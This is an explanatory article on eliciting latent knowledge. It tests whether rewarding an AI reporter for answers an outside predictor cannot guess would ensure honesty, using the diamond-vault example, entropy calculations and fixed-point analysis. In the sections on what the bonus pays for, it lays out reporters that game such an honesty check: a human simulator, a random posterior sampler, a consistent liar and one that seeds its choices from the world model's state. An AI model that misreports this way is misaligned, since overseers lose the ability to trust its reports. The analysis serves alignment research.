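# Unpredictable reports as a test of honesty in AI agents

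## What is the proposal, and what problem is it for?

One proposal for getting an AI agent to report what it believes is to reward or accept its report only if a separate model, the outside predictor, cannot guess it in advance. The predictor lacks the agent's private knowledge, so a report it cannot guess seems to draw on that knowledge.

The proposal addresses a problem with how developers train AI systems to answer questions. Developers grade a system's answers and adjust the system until it earns good grades. But people can grade only the answers they can check, and for those questions the true answer is usually the one they already believe. A system can therefore earn good grades either by reporting what it knows or by working out what its graders think and repeating it. These two kinds of system give different answers only on questions where the graders are mistaken or don't know the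 answer, which are also the questions for which people would want a better-informed system.

The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, limiting it to plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether an object is still in a room. The AI system may know more than the person asking because it has more data or because it interprets the same data better, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe a drone that streams its camera and laser measurements to a human operator. The operator receives every point the laser returns but can't interpret them, while the drone may have a good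 estimate of the shape and distance of the objects around it.

### Honest and truthful reports

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which people often treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. An answer is truthful if it states the actual value of the thing asked about, and honest if it states the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed.

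The running example is an agent that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Suppose we change the example so that the wind gauge is jammed at zero and the agent has no sign of this. If it answers "no wind" during a gale, its answer is honest but false. Now suppose the agent has inferred that the gauge is stuck and a gale is likely, but answers "no wind" because its grader sees only the gauge. That answer is dishonest, even if the air happens to be still and the answer is true.

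Honesty is more reasonable to ask for than truth, since any agent can state its best guess but no agent knows everything. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. This suggests training honesty by rewarding true answers, but developers cannot base their feedback on facts hidden from them. The impossibility theorem in the paper's title builds on that limit.

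### The vault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators, often through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. The system is built around a world model, which the Center calls "the predictor". It takes what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and computes what the camera would show next. People rate the predicted pictures, and the system searches for actions whose pictures they would rate highly.

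This arrangement can't distinguish a safe diamond from a picture of one. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, or takes it and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a full pedestal, people looking at the picture will approve. But the world model's internal state has to register the theft in some form, because the model can't reliably predict a picture that results from tampering without taking the tampering into account.

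So the developers attach a second output, called the reporter, to the same internal computation and train it to answer questions in plain language. They train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so that human graders are confident of the right answers. They hope that a reporter that answers well in these scenes will still answer well when the tampering is too subtle for people to see.

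Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of such training. The **direct translator** puts the world model's knowledge into human terms. A person may think of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the world model records what occupies each point in space. The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and gives the human category that covers it. The **human simulator** uses only what people could observe, the video and the actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

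On the training scenes, the two reporters give identical answers and get identical grades, so the grades don't push training towards the translator. They may even favour the simulator, because people wrote the labels. Where people made a mistake, a reporter that imitates them repeats it and scores higher than one that answers correctly.

Adding more cameras does not solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises the concern that a better human simulator will predict the readings of every sensor, including any the developers held back, and then output what a person would infer from all of them. This need not take much more computation than simulating a person who watches one screen.

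If the graded answers do not distinguish between the reporters, the usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that favours one model over another when both fit the data. Christiano and colleagues considered several, including a penalty on complicated reporters, on the thought that a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only a dictionary. They objected that the dictionary grows with the world model. If the world model represents a room as a cloud of atoms, then a rule for finding "a person" in it may be longer than a description of how people reason about rooms. They also found counterexamples to each of the other penalties (on computing time, on reading late stages of the world model's calculation, on working equally well with many different world models, and on inconsistent answers), though they thought some of them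 promising.

### Why variable answers looked like a sign of honesty

The unpredictability bonus is another regulariser of this kind, and its appeal is easiest to see with numbers. The Center attaches no probabilities to its vault, so the following figures are invented. Among scenes with a normal picture, the diamond is safe with probability 0.9. People who see only the picture hold that same probability. The world model's state settles the matter every time. (In the Center's story people see the list of actions as well, but they cannot follow it, so the picture can stand for everything they are able to use.)

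The question is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| Picture | What happened | Probability, given the picture | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on pedestal | Diamond is safe | 0.9 | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond on pedestal | Diamond stolen, picture faked | 0.1 | "Yes" | "No" |

The human simulator uses only the picture, so it gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same. The direct translator sometimes gives different answers for the same picture. Someone who knew only the picture could therefore predict the simulator's answer perfectly but would sometimes be wrong about the translator's.

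In information theory, entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. An outcome of probability *p* carries a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, and the entropy of a variable is its average surprise, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less, because "heads" is a good guess. Heads carries 0.152 bits of surprise and tails 3.322, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

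Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and calls out the result, where X is the toss and Y is the call. If the friend is always right, the conditional entropy is 0 bits. If the friend misreads one toss in four, it is 0.811 bits. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the amount of uncertainty the call removes. A fair toss starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the call removes 1 bit if the friend is always right, 0.189 bits if the friend misreads one toss in four, and 0 bits if the friend is watching a different coin.

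In the vault example, the report corresponds to the coin, and whatever the outside predictor can see corresponds to the friend's call. Given a normal picture, the human simulator's report has a conditional entropy of 0 bits, while the direct translator's has 0.469 bits, the same as the lopsided coin. The world model's state determines the translator's answer, so anyone who could read the state would have no uncertainty about the report. The translator's report therefore has 0.469 bits of mutual information with the state beyond what the picture reveals, and the simulator's report has none.

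A bonus equal to the outside predictor's surprise would follow the same pattern. Once the outside predictor has learned the translator's habits, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so the translator receives only 0.152 bits for answering "yes" but 3.322 bits for answering "no". The largest bonus therefore goes to reporting a theft that nobody watching the screen could have noticed. The simulator receives nothing for either answer. When the picture settles the question, as when it plainly shows a robber leaving with the stone, both reporters are fully predictable and the bonus can't distinguish them, so those scenes are left to the human graders.

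All this shows that an honest report in the vault is hard to predict from the picture. A training reward depends on the converse, that a hard-to-predict report is honest. The Center had already objected that a reporter can also make its answers hard to predict by picking them at random.

### Where the suggestion comes from

No founding paper seems to exist. The closest published statement is a short passage in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from March 2022. The Center had invited the public to submit training strategies, and it sorted the 197 proposals it received into families. One family aimed to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening in the world. In discussing this family, the Center describes the pair of vaults with identical pictures, notes that only the direct translator distinguishes them, and suggests rewarding reporters whose answers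 vary more. A developer could measure that variation by "the difficulty of predicting their answers", or by how much the answers change when the world model's state changes.

The Center's statement does not specify who would do the predicting or from what information, and it gives no formula or experiment. The outside predictor with its restricted view is one way to supply the missing details. How hard an answer is to predict depends on who is predicting it, and a party that sees what people see is the natural choice because the human simulator works from the same information. The Center also did not recommend the idea. To win a prize, a strategy had to survive every counterexample already on the Center's list. Entries in this family failed against one of them, the randomising reporter, so the best received honorable mentions, worth $1,000 each.

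*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest rules, suggests a more general reservation. It says that better data alone would probably not solve the problem, and that a solution would probably need a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The Center said it would hold clever penalties on behaviour to a higher bar. A bonus for unpredictable answers also acts on behaviour, since the outside predictor compares answers with pictures and never looks inside the reporter.

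A related idea has been proposed for another problem, informed oversight. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the difficulty one agent has in overseeing another whose reward it controls, even when the overseer is smarter. Taylor (2016) listed it among eight research topics in machine learning. A forum post, *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, notes that many different actions may look good to the overseer, so the agent may choose one that is secretly bad. It proposes rewarding the agent for the entropy of its actions in addition to the overseer's rating. The best policy is then a single distribution spread over many good-looking actions, with more weight on those the overseer rates higher.

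One reply to the post considers a scheme similar to the outside predictor: training a second model to estimate the probability of each of the agent's actions, and rewarding the agent with −log of that estimate, a surprise bonus of the kind worked out above. The reply rejects the scheme because a second model that cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones will not detect that the agent is producing only bad ones. It therefore cannot penalise a bad action without also penalising the good ones that resemble it.

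The thread is about actions, and nobody in it proposes unpredictability as a test of whether a report is honest, so it is related to the later suggestion but is not an earlier version of it. The second model's lack of information is a flaw in the oversight scheme, because the bonus has to reflect how the agent's actions are distributed and the second model cannot detect the distinction that matters. The vault scheme, however, depends on that lack of information. If an outside predictor could detect whether the diamond was there, it would always predict the answer of the direct translator, and this honest reporter would earn no bonus.

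## How is the condition written as a fixed point?

Writing the unpredictability bonus as a formula means treating the reporter and the outside predictor as players in a game and stating what each gains.

Four letters describe the game. O is what the outside predictor sees, which in the vault is the picture. Z is the reporter's private state, here the internal state of the world model. Y is the truth about the matter in question, and A is the report. On each occasion the outside predictor looks at O and gives every possible answer *a* a probability p(a|O), read as "the probability of *a* given O". The reporter, which has both O and Z, then answers. The two sides have these aims:

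- The outside predictor minimises its average surprise at the report, −log p(A|O).
- The reporter maximises the average of r + λ × (−log p(A|O)), where r is the grade that people give the answer.

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how many grade points one unit of surprise is worth. Y appears in neither line, so the truth can affect the reporter's reward for a given answer only if the graders know something about it.

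The guess does not affect the grade, so an outside predictor that minimises its own surprise also minimises the reporter's total. This makes it a game of pure conflict. Neural network researchers have used such games since the 1990s. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, reviews one called predictability minimization, in which one network encodes data and a second network tries to predict the components of the code. The encoder maximises the same quantity that the second network minimises. This game is used to model the data and does not involve honesty.

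### The best guess

Take a single picture, and let π(a) be the fraction of occasions on which the reporter gives answer *a* when that picture appears, averaged over all the private states that could lie behind it. The outside predictor's average surprise splits into two parts:

−Σ π(a) log p(a) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) + Σ π(a) log [π(a)/p(a)]

The first part is the entropy of the report, which doesn't depend on the guess. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise from guessing with the wrong frequencies. It is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, the sum Σ π(a) ln [p(a)/π(a)] is at most Σ p(a) − Σ π(a), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The second part is this sum with its sign reversed, and it equals zero only when p(a) = π(a) for every answer.

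The best guess is therefore the reporter's true frequency of each answer given O. With this guess, the average surprise over pictures is the conditional entropy H(A|O), and the bonus is λ times that. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, base their analysis of a similar guessing game on the same inequality.

In the vault example, the best predictor of the direct translator's reports has an average surprise of 0.469 bits, as found earlier. If the outside predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, its average surprise rises to 1 bit. If it gives 0.99, the average is 0.677 bits. A poorly trained outside predictor therefore gives the reporter a reward above the conditional entropy, even though the reporter has conveyed no extra information.

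### The exponential formula

A fixed point of the game is a pair of rules, one for the reporter and one for the outside predictor, in which each is the best reply to the other. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. The predictor's guess must match the reporter's frequencies, while the condition on the reporter depends on what the graders can see.

Suppose the graders see only O. The grade then depends only on the answer and the picture, so we can write it r(a,O). The following result is an original derivation and has no published source for this game, although its steps are standard. If λ is positive, the grades are finite and the list of possible answers is finite, then the fixed point has

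p(a|O) = exp(r(a,O)/λ) / Σ exp(r(b,O)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the answers *b* and logarithms are natural from here on. (The natural unit of surprise is the nat, which is 1.443 bits, so 0.469 bits is 0.325 nats.)

To see why, hold the guess fixed. Giving answer *a* pays r(a,O) − λ ln p(a|O), whatever the private state happens to be. A reporter at its best therefore uses only the answers that pay the most. It must also use every answer at least sometimes. If it never gave some answer, the outside predictor's best guess would put that answer's probability at zero, and giving it even once would earn an unlimited bonus. So all the answers pay the same amount, c:

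r(a,O) − λ ln p(a|O) = c

Rearranging gives p(a|O) = exp((r(a,O) − c)/λ). The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes c at λ ln Σ exp(r(b,O)/λ) and gives the formula. Conversely, if the guess follows the formula, every answer yields c, so the reporter can't gain by changing how often it gives each answer. If the reporter's frequencies match the guess, the outside predictor can't gain by changing its guess either. Each picture therefore has exactly one set of equilibrium frequencies.

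The formula does not specify how the answers relate to Y. A reporter's rule sets how often it gives each answer for each combination of O and Z. The fixed point requires only that these rates, averaged over the private states Z for a given O, equal p(a|O). Z may completely determine the answer or have no effect on it.

The same mathematics appears in reinforcement learning, where developers often add a bonus for random behaviour. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximising reward under an information penalty is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who reduces the rewards for the agent's choices. The adversary's best strategy makes the agent indifferent among those choices, just as all the answers here give the reporter the same reward, c. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your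 Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended this to decisions over many steps and to other penalties. When the penalty measures the distance from uniformly random behaviour, the adversary's worst change makes the reward r(a) − λ ln π(a), apart from a constant. The reporter receives this same reward once the outside predictor has learned its frequencies. The adversary in those papers is a way of interpreting a training objective, whereas the outside predictor would be a second model that a developer trains.

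Grünwald and Dawid show that, under mild conditions, the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average of some quantity has the same exponential form as the formula. If the quantity is the grade, the equilibrium reporter is the hardest to predict of all reporters with the same average grade on a picture. The formula therefore describes the most variation a reporter can show for a given level of approval, which is a different property from accuracy.

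### The vault at the fixed point

When the picture looks normal, the diamond is safe with probability 0.9, and the two possible answers are "safe" and "stolen". Graders who see only the picture approve each answer with the probability they give it of being true, so "safe" earns an average grade of 0.9 and "stolen" earns 0.1. The formula makes "safe" exp(0.8/λ) times as frequent as "stolen". Setting λ = 0.8/ln 9, about 0.364, makes that ratio 9, so the answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

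At those frequencies, the two answers have the same total reward, 0.938. "Safe" gets 0.9 from the grade and 0.364 × 0.105 = 0.038 from the bonus. "Stolen" gets 0.1 from the grade and 0.364 × 2.303 = 0.838 from the bonus.

The direct translator says "stolen" in exactly the 10% of scenes where a theft has happened, so it has the equilibrium frequencies. The posterior sampler, a reporter that picks its answer at random with the probabilities a human would assign, has them too. The Alignment Research Center described how such a reporter could use the world model's state as a source of random digits to choose one of the possible worlds that fit the picture. A third reporter with the same frequencies is worse than random because it never reports a real theft and reports a theft in one out of nine scenes where the diamond is safe.

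| Reporter | When it says "stolen" | True answers | Average grade | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | Never | 90% | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Direct translator | In every theft, and only then | 100% | 0.820 | 0.118 | 0.938 |
| Posterior sampler | In a random 10% of scenes | 82% | 0.820 | 0.118 | 0.938 |
| False alarms only | In one ninth of the safe scenes | 80% | 0.820 | 0.118 | 0.938 |

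With the bonus, the human simulator scores below the honest reporter, the direct translator, as the bonus's supporters wanted. But the other two reporters score exactly as well as the direct translator, although both are right less often than the human simulator. This tie depends on the assumption that graders see only O, which is also the situation for which people wanted the bonus. If graders sometimes learned what had really happened, the grade would depend on Y and could separate the tied reporters.

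Even the tie depends on λ. At λ = 0.2, the equilibrium reporter answers "stolen" only 1.8% of the time. The direct translator then scores 0.885, less than the 0.9 that the human simulator gets by always answering "safe". The direct translator scores lower than the simulator whenever λ is below about 0.246. At λ = 1, the equilibrium reporter answers "stolen" 31% of the time, so at least two thirds of its theft reports are false.

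The right value of λ also changes from picture to picture. If the diamond were safe with probability 0.99 given another picture, and graders approved answers at the matching rates, λ would have to be 0.98/ln 99, or about 0.213. A developer could avoid this by having graders score each answer at λ times the logarithm of the probability they gave it. Then exp(r/λ) would equal their probability for every picture. The equilibrium frequencies would match the graders' beliefs for any positive λ, and the posterior sampler would still tie with the direct translator wherever those beliefs were well calibrated.

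Without graded reward, r is zero for every answer, and the formula makes all answers equally likely, so the reporter answers a yes-or-no question each way half the time. The direct translator is not at a fixed point in this case. If the outside predictor expects "safe" nine times in ten, "stolen" always earns more reward, and the reporter gains by reporting thefts that never happened. Some grading is therefore necessary to keep honest reporting in equilibrium on any question whose answers are not evenly balanced.

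A fixed point is a state in which training could come to rest, but the derivation does not show that training reaches it. Suppose λ is 0.364 and the outside predictor gives "safe" a probability of 0.95, which is slightly too high. The reward is then 0.919 for "safe" and 1.191 for "stolen". If the reporter switches entirely to the better answer, it will say "stolen" every time. The outside predictor then learns to expect "stolen", which makes "safe" the better answer, and the two can keep swinging back and forth. Smaller adjustments by both may damp the swings, but the derivation does not cover them.

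### A reporter that contradicts the guess

So far, the reporter has answered without seeing the guess. Suppose instead that it reads the guess first and then contradicts it. If the outside predictor has to name a single answer, there is no fixed point, because a guess of "safe" leads to the report "stolen" and a guess of "stolen" leads to the report "safe". In the version of the proposal where the developer accepts a report only if the outside predictor failed to guess it, every report from this reporter would pass, even though none would depend on what happened to the diamond.

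If the outside predictor gives probabilities, a fixed point exists. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to "safe". The reporter gives the more surprising answer, which is "safe" when *p* is below 1/2 and "stolen" when *p* is above 1/2. At 1/2 the two answers are equally surprising, so any mixture of them is a best reply. The fixed point is a prediction of 1/2 and a reporter that flips a fair coin, since each is a best reply to the other.

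Two theorems explain why probabilities help. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that alter their own outcomes. It defines a fixed point as a forecast *p* for which f(p) = p, where f(p) is what the forecaster believes after announcing *p*. Brouwer's theorem guarantees such a point when f is continuous. The contradicting reporter's response is not continuous, since its probability of saying "safe" drops from 1 to 0 as *p* passes 1/2. If it always said "safe" at exactly 1/2, no *p* would be a fixed point.

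Kakutani's theorem handles this case by assigning each *p* a set of permitted responses instead of a single one. It guarantees a point that belongs to its own set, provided that four conditions hold:

- The possible values of *p* form a closed, bounded and convex region. (Convex means that it contains everything between any two of its members.)
- Every set of responses has at least one member.
- Every set of responses is convex.
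- The limit of any sequence of permitted pairs, each a value of *p* with one of its responses, is itself a permitted pair.

For the contradicting reporter, the set contains only 1 when *p* is below 1/2, only 0 when *p* is above 1/2, and everything from 0 to 1 when *p* is 1/2. All four conditions hold, and 1/2 is a fixed point because it belongs to its own set. Without coin flips, the set at 1/2 would contain only 0 and 1, and the gap between them would exclude 1/2, so there would be no fixed point.

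A graded reward changes the switching point, but the fixed point still exists. In the vault with λ at 0.364, a reporter that sees the outside predictor's guess says "stolen" when the predictor assigns "safe" a probability above 0.9, and "safe" when the probability is below 0.9. The equilibrium is at 0.9, as in the exponential formula. Showing the reporter a probabilistic guess therefore leaves the equilibrium frequencies unchanged, though it lets the reporter exploit any error in the guess immediately.

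### Reflective oracles

The contradicting reporter is a form of an old puzzle about programs that predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces the puzzle with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The outside predictor corresponds to the first player and the contradicting reporter to the second. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each could work out what the other will do, the losing player would always have a reason to change its choice, so no pair of choices is consistent. If each tries to find out by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

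The paper's solution is an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program submits a question of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where M may itself consult the same oracle. For programs that are certain to finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules:

- If the probability is above *p*, it answers 1 (yes).
- If the probability is below *p*, it answers 0 (no).
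- If the probability equals *p*, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries a reflective oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If *x* is the probability that the oracle answers 1, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1, so *x* would be 1 and 1 − *x* would be 0. If 1 − *x* were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0, so *x* would be 0 and 1 − *x* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *x* must be 1/2. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip.

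To prove that a reflective oracle exists for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues put the oracle's answer probabilities and the programs' output probabilities into one infinite list. For each such list, they define a set of updated lists that fit the rules above and each program's next step of computation. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some list belongs to its own set, and that list describes a reflective oracle. They also show that when agents in a game use the oracle to choose their best actions, they play a Nash equilibrium, and any randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

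Wyeth and colleagues describe how a program can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probability to any desired precision. The program asks about one threshold after another, halving the range of possible values each time. The oracle avoids the contradiction because its random answers at exact equality prevent the program from determining the value exactly. These random answers also limit the oracle's power. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that no program can use a reflective oracle to decide reliably whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. It also proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce better and better approximations to it but can't compute how close they are.

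Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies these oracles to a forecaster that learns from a sequence of bits. The forecaster weighs every source of bits that a program with access to the oracle could produce, including sources that react to its forecasts. Kusum builds on a known guarantee that the forecaster's total surprise exceeds that of any such source by at most the length, in bits, of the source's shortest description. It follows, although this is not in the paper, that against a source that always outputs the bit with the lower forecast probability, the forecaster eventually always forecasts 1/2, the fixed point of the contradiction game. Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the source gives the next bit probability 1 and the forecaster gives it less than 1/2, so the forecaster's total surprise grows by more than one bit relative to the source's. On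 average, this can happen fewer times than there are bits in the source's shortest description.

A question to the oracle includes the program's full description, whereas the outside predictor is given only O and has to learn the reporter's frequencies from past reports. Even with much more information, the oracle can't predict which answer the contradicting program will give. The program uses no private information about the world, and its output is unpredictable only because it depends on a prediction of itself.

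## Is an unpredictable report an honest one?

The bonus would be a sound test of honesty if honest reports were always unpredictable and unpredictable reports were always honest. Neither is true.

### Honest reports that anyone could guess

If someone asks an AI system for the capital of France, the honest answer is "Paris". A predictor without access to the system's private state will assign that answer a probability near 1, so the report receives almost no bonus.

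The harsher version of the proposal discards any report that the outside predictor guesses correctly. In the vault, the best single guess from a normal picture is "safe", so this version rejects every "safe" report from the direct translator and accepts only its reports of theft. The rejected reports make up nine in ten of the translator's reports, and all of them are true.

A predictable answer can be honest or dishonest. A forum post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, imagines a chatbot in 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts. Someone asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. In one version, the chatbot thinks he probably is, but answers "false" because the person asking is a clergyman who would be angry. In another, it answers "false" because the idea contradicts the Pope, whom it believes. An outside predictor that had read the same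 texts would guess "false" both times, although only the second answer is honest.

### What the bonus pays for

By the definition of mutual information, the conditional entropy that sets the bonus is a sum:

H(A|O) = I(A;Z|O) + H(A|Z,O)

I(A;Z|O) is the information the report carries about the private state Z beyond what the picture reveals. H(A|Z,O) is noise, the uncertainty about the report that remains when both the private state and the picture are known. The identity is standard, but its application to the unpredictability bonus is an original derivation with no published source.

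Neither term includes the truth, Y. A reporter can raise the noise by flipping coins. It can raise the information about Z by reporting any feature of its private state, even one unrelated to the diamond, or by reporting the relevant feature in a misleading code.

The table below scores five reporters on the vault's normal picture, where the diamond is safe with probability 0.9. The last three columns are in bits and leave out the factor λ. They apply when the outside predictor has learned each reporter's habits. The posterior sampler here has its own random number generator.

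| Reporter | What it answers | Information about Z (bits) | Noise (bits) | Bonus (bits) | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Honest reporter (direct translator) | What happened | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 100% |
| Posterior sampler | "Safe" with probability 0.9, at random | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 82% |
| Fair coin | "Safe" or "stolen" with equal probability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
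| Consistent liar | The opposite of what happened | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 0% |

The coin gets the highest bonus, but its reports carry no information about the diamond. The honest reporter can't match it, because a report that always equals the truth is only as uncertain as the truth. When the picture looks normal, that uncertainty is 0.469 bits. Any bonus above that must come from something other than what happened to the diamond.

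The liar ties with the honest reporter because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not on which answer has which probability. The honest reporter says "safe" 90% of the time and "stolen" 10% of the time, and the liar does the reverse, so the average surprise is the same. In general, H(f(A)|O) = H(A|O) for any one-to-one relabelling f of the answers. Relabelling also leaves the information and the noise unchanged, since anyone who knows the code can turn f(A) back into A. If the question were which of four rooms held the diamond, there would be 24 ways to match rooms to answers, and all of them would earn the same bonus even though only one is honest.

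The code can even vary from picture to picture, because the bonus is an average over pictures and swapping the answers for one picture doesn't change that picture's contribution. A reporter could therefore tell the truth in every scene people can check and invert its answers in the rest, with no effect on its bonus.

Human grades give some protection. Suppose, as before, that "safe" earns a grade of 0.9 and "stolen" 0.1, and that λ is 0.364 per nat (0.252 per bit). The honest reporter's total reward is then 0.938, the coin's is 0.752 and the liar's is 0.298. But the liar scores badly only because it constantly reports theft, which the graders already think unlikely. If safety and theft were equally likely given the picture, and the graders knew this, both answers would earn the same grade. All three reporters would then tie on the kind of question where people most need help.

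The accept-or-reject version has a similar weakness. An outside predictor that picks the most likely answer would guess "safe" for the sampler and "stolen" for the liar. The developer would then accept only the sampler's reports of theft, 10% of which are true, and the liar's reports of safety, all of which are false.

### The world model's state as a seed

In the table, the sampler's bonus consists entirely of noise, so a developer might try to measure the noise and leave it out of the reward. The counterexample that the Alignment Research Center raised against this family of proposals also defeats that repair. Its reporter needs no random number generator, because it uses the world model's state as a seed, a set of bits that serve only to make a choice look random. The reporter could work as follows:

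1. From the picture, it works out which possible worlds a person would consider, and how probable the person would find each one.
2. It takes some digits from the world model's state, perhaps from the numbers that record drifting dust, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1.
3. It uses that number to choose one of the possible worlds. In the vault, a number below 0.9 selects a world where the diamond is safe, and a higher number selects one where a thief has taken it.
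4. It answers every question as though the chosen world were the real one.

Someone who knew both the picture and the state could now work out the answer exactly, so the noise is 0 bits and the information about Z is 0.469 bits, the same as for the honest reporter. But if the digits are unrelated to the theft, the answer is useless, because the probability that the diamond is gone is 10% whether this reporter says "stolen" or "safe".

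The Center's alternative reward is for answers that change with the world model's state. The seeded sampler would earn this reward too, because different digits select different worlds. Checking its answers against each other would not expose it either, because they all describe a single possible world.

A developer could penalize complicated or slow reporters, hoping that the sampler would receive a larger penalty than the translator. The Alignment Research Center answers that where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, the seeded sampler is too. The sampler is the simulator plus a step that draws a world, so its penalty is smaller than the translator's whenever that step adds less than the gap between the simulator's penalty and the translator's. The Center's contest rules allow this gap to be arbitrarily large. To answer one question, the translator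 may have to consult a fixed fraction of an enormous world model, while reasoning within the human's smaller model stays easy.

This argument assumes that the drawing step is easy. Drawing a whole world with the right probabilities can be harder than naming the most likely answer to a single question. The rules assume that reasoning is easy only for questions that a human interrogator could think of, but a sampler that works on those questions would still earn the bonus whenever people ask them.

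The Center was looking for a training strategy with no conceivable failure, and it acknowledges in its rules that the situations it describes may never come up in practice. The seeded sampler therefore proves that the bonus cannot guarantee honesty. Whether ordinary training would produce such a sampler is an open empirical question.

### An entrant's objection

An entrant who posts as P. argued, in a comment on the forum copy of the Alignment Research Center's contest results, that the randomising counterexample does not defeat one of P.'s entries. The organiser replied that the Center had grouped that entry with a different family of proposals, which train a reporter to be useful to a second AI.

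A reporter normally takes the world model's state and produces an answer. In the entry, P. proposes the reverse, which is to train a generator that takes a question and its correct answer and produces the state. To answer a new question, the developer would calculate the probability of the generator producing the actual state given each possible answer, multiply it by that answer's prior probability, and choose the answer with the highest result. P. compares this to an image generator. Given the word "dog", it is very unlikely to draw a cat, so a picture of a cat is strong evidence against the label "dog".

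P. is right that randomising does not defeat this scheme. Human labels determine the correct answers during training and the objective does not reward variety, so drawing answers from a random seed would gain nothing. But the entry avoids the problem because it has no unpredictability bonus, so its success would not answer the objection to using one.

It is also uncertain whether the entry would produce honest answers. P. argues that the simplest generator goes straight from "the diamond is there" to a representation of a diamond. A generator based on human beliefs would need extra computation to work out which worlds, including faked ones, a person would think consistent with the answer. Another commenter objected that a rival generator could perform well in training without translating or imitating a person.

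The organiser then sketched such a rival, which trusts the person's answer only until it has generated evidence of hidden tampering. In a tampered scene, the answer "safe" would no longer make the actual state improbable, so the method could fail to reject the rival. The organiser admitted that the sketch was not yet formal. P. responded that the extra step brings no advantage in training, where the person is always right, but later marked that comment as no longer endorsed.

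The organiser also worried that a single answer would improve the generator's predictions so little that the generator might ignore it. A yes-or-no answer can remove at most one bit of uncertainty, while the state of a large world model may consist of millions of numbers.

### Reports whose changes average to zero

Honest reports do have one kind of unpredictability, provided that the reporter gives probabilities and revises them correctly. It concerns changes in the report. If bₜ is the probability that the reporter gives at time *t*, then

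E[bₜ₊₁ | bₜ] = bₜ,

which means that the next report, averaged over everything the reporter might learn in between, equals the present one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The condition holds because a reporter that expected its probability to rise on average would already have reason to raise it.

Suppose a reporter that can't read the world model's state gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and is about to see the reading of a scale under the pedestal. The scale reads normal whenever the diamond is there, and half the time when a thief has swapped it for a fake. A normal reading therefore has probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it raises the report to 0.9/0.95 = 0.947. An abnormal reading proves theft and lowers the report to 0. The average report after the reading is 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.9, the same as the report before it.

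*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) informally states the condition as nobody being able to predict the direction of a change in belief. That is slightly too strong. In the example, a rise is 19 times as likely as a fall, but the rise is small and the rare fall is large enough to balance it. The condition only requires the expected change to be zero *on average*.

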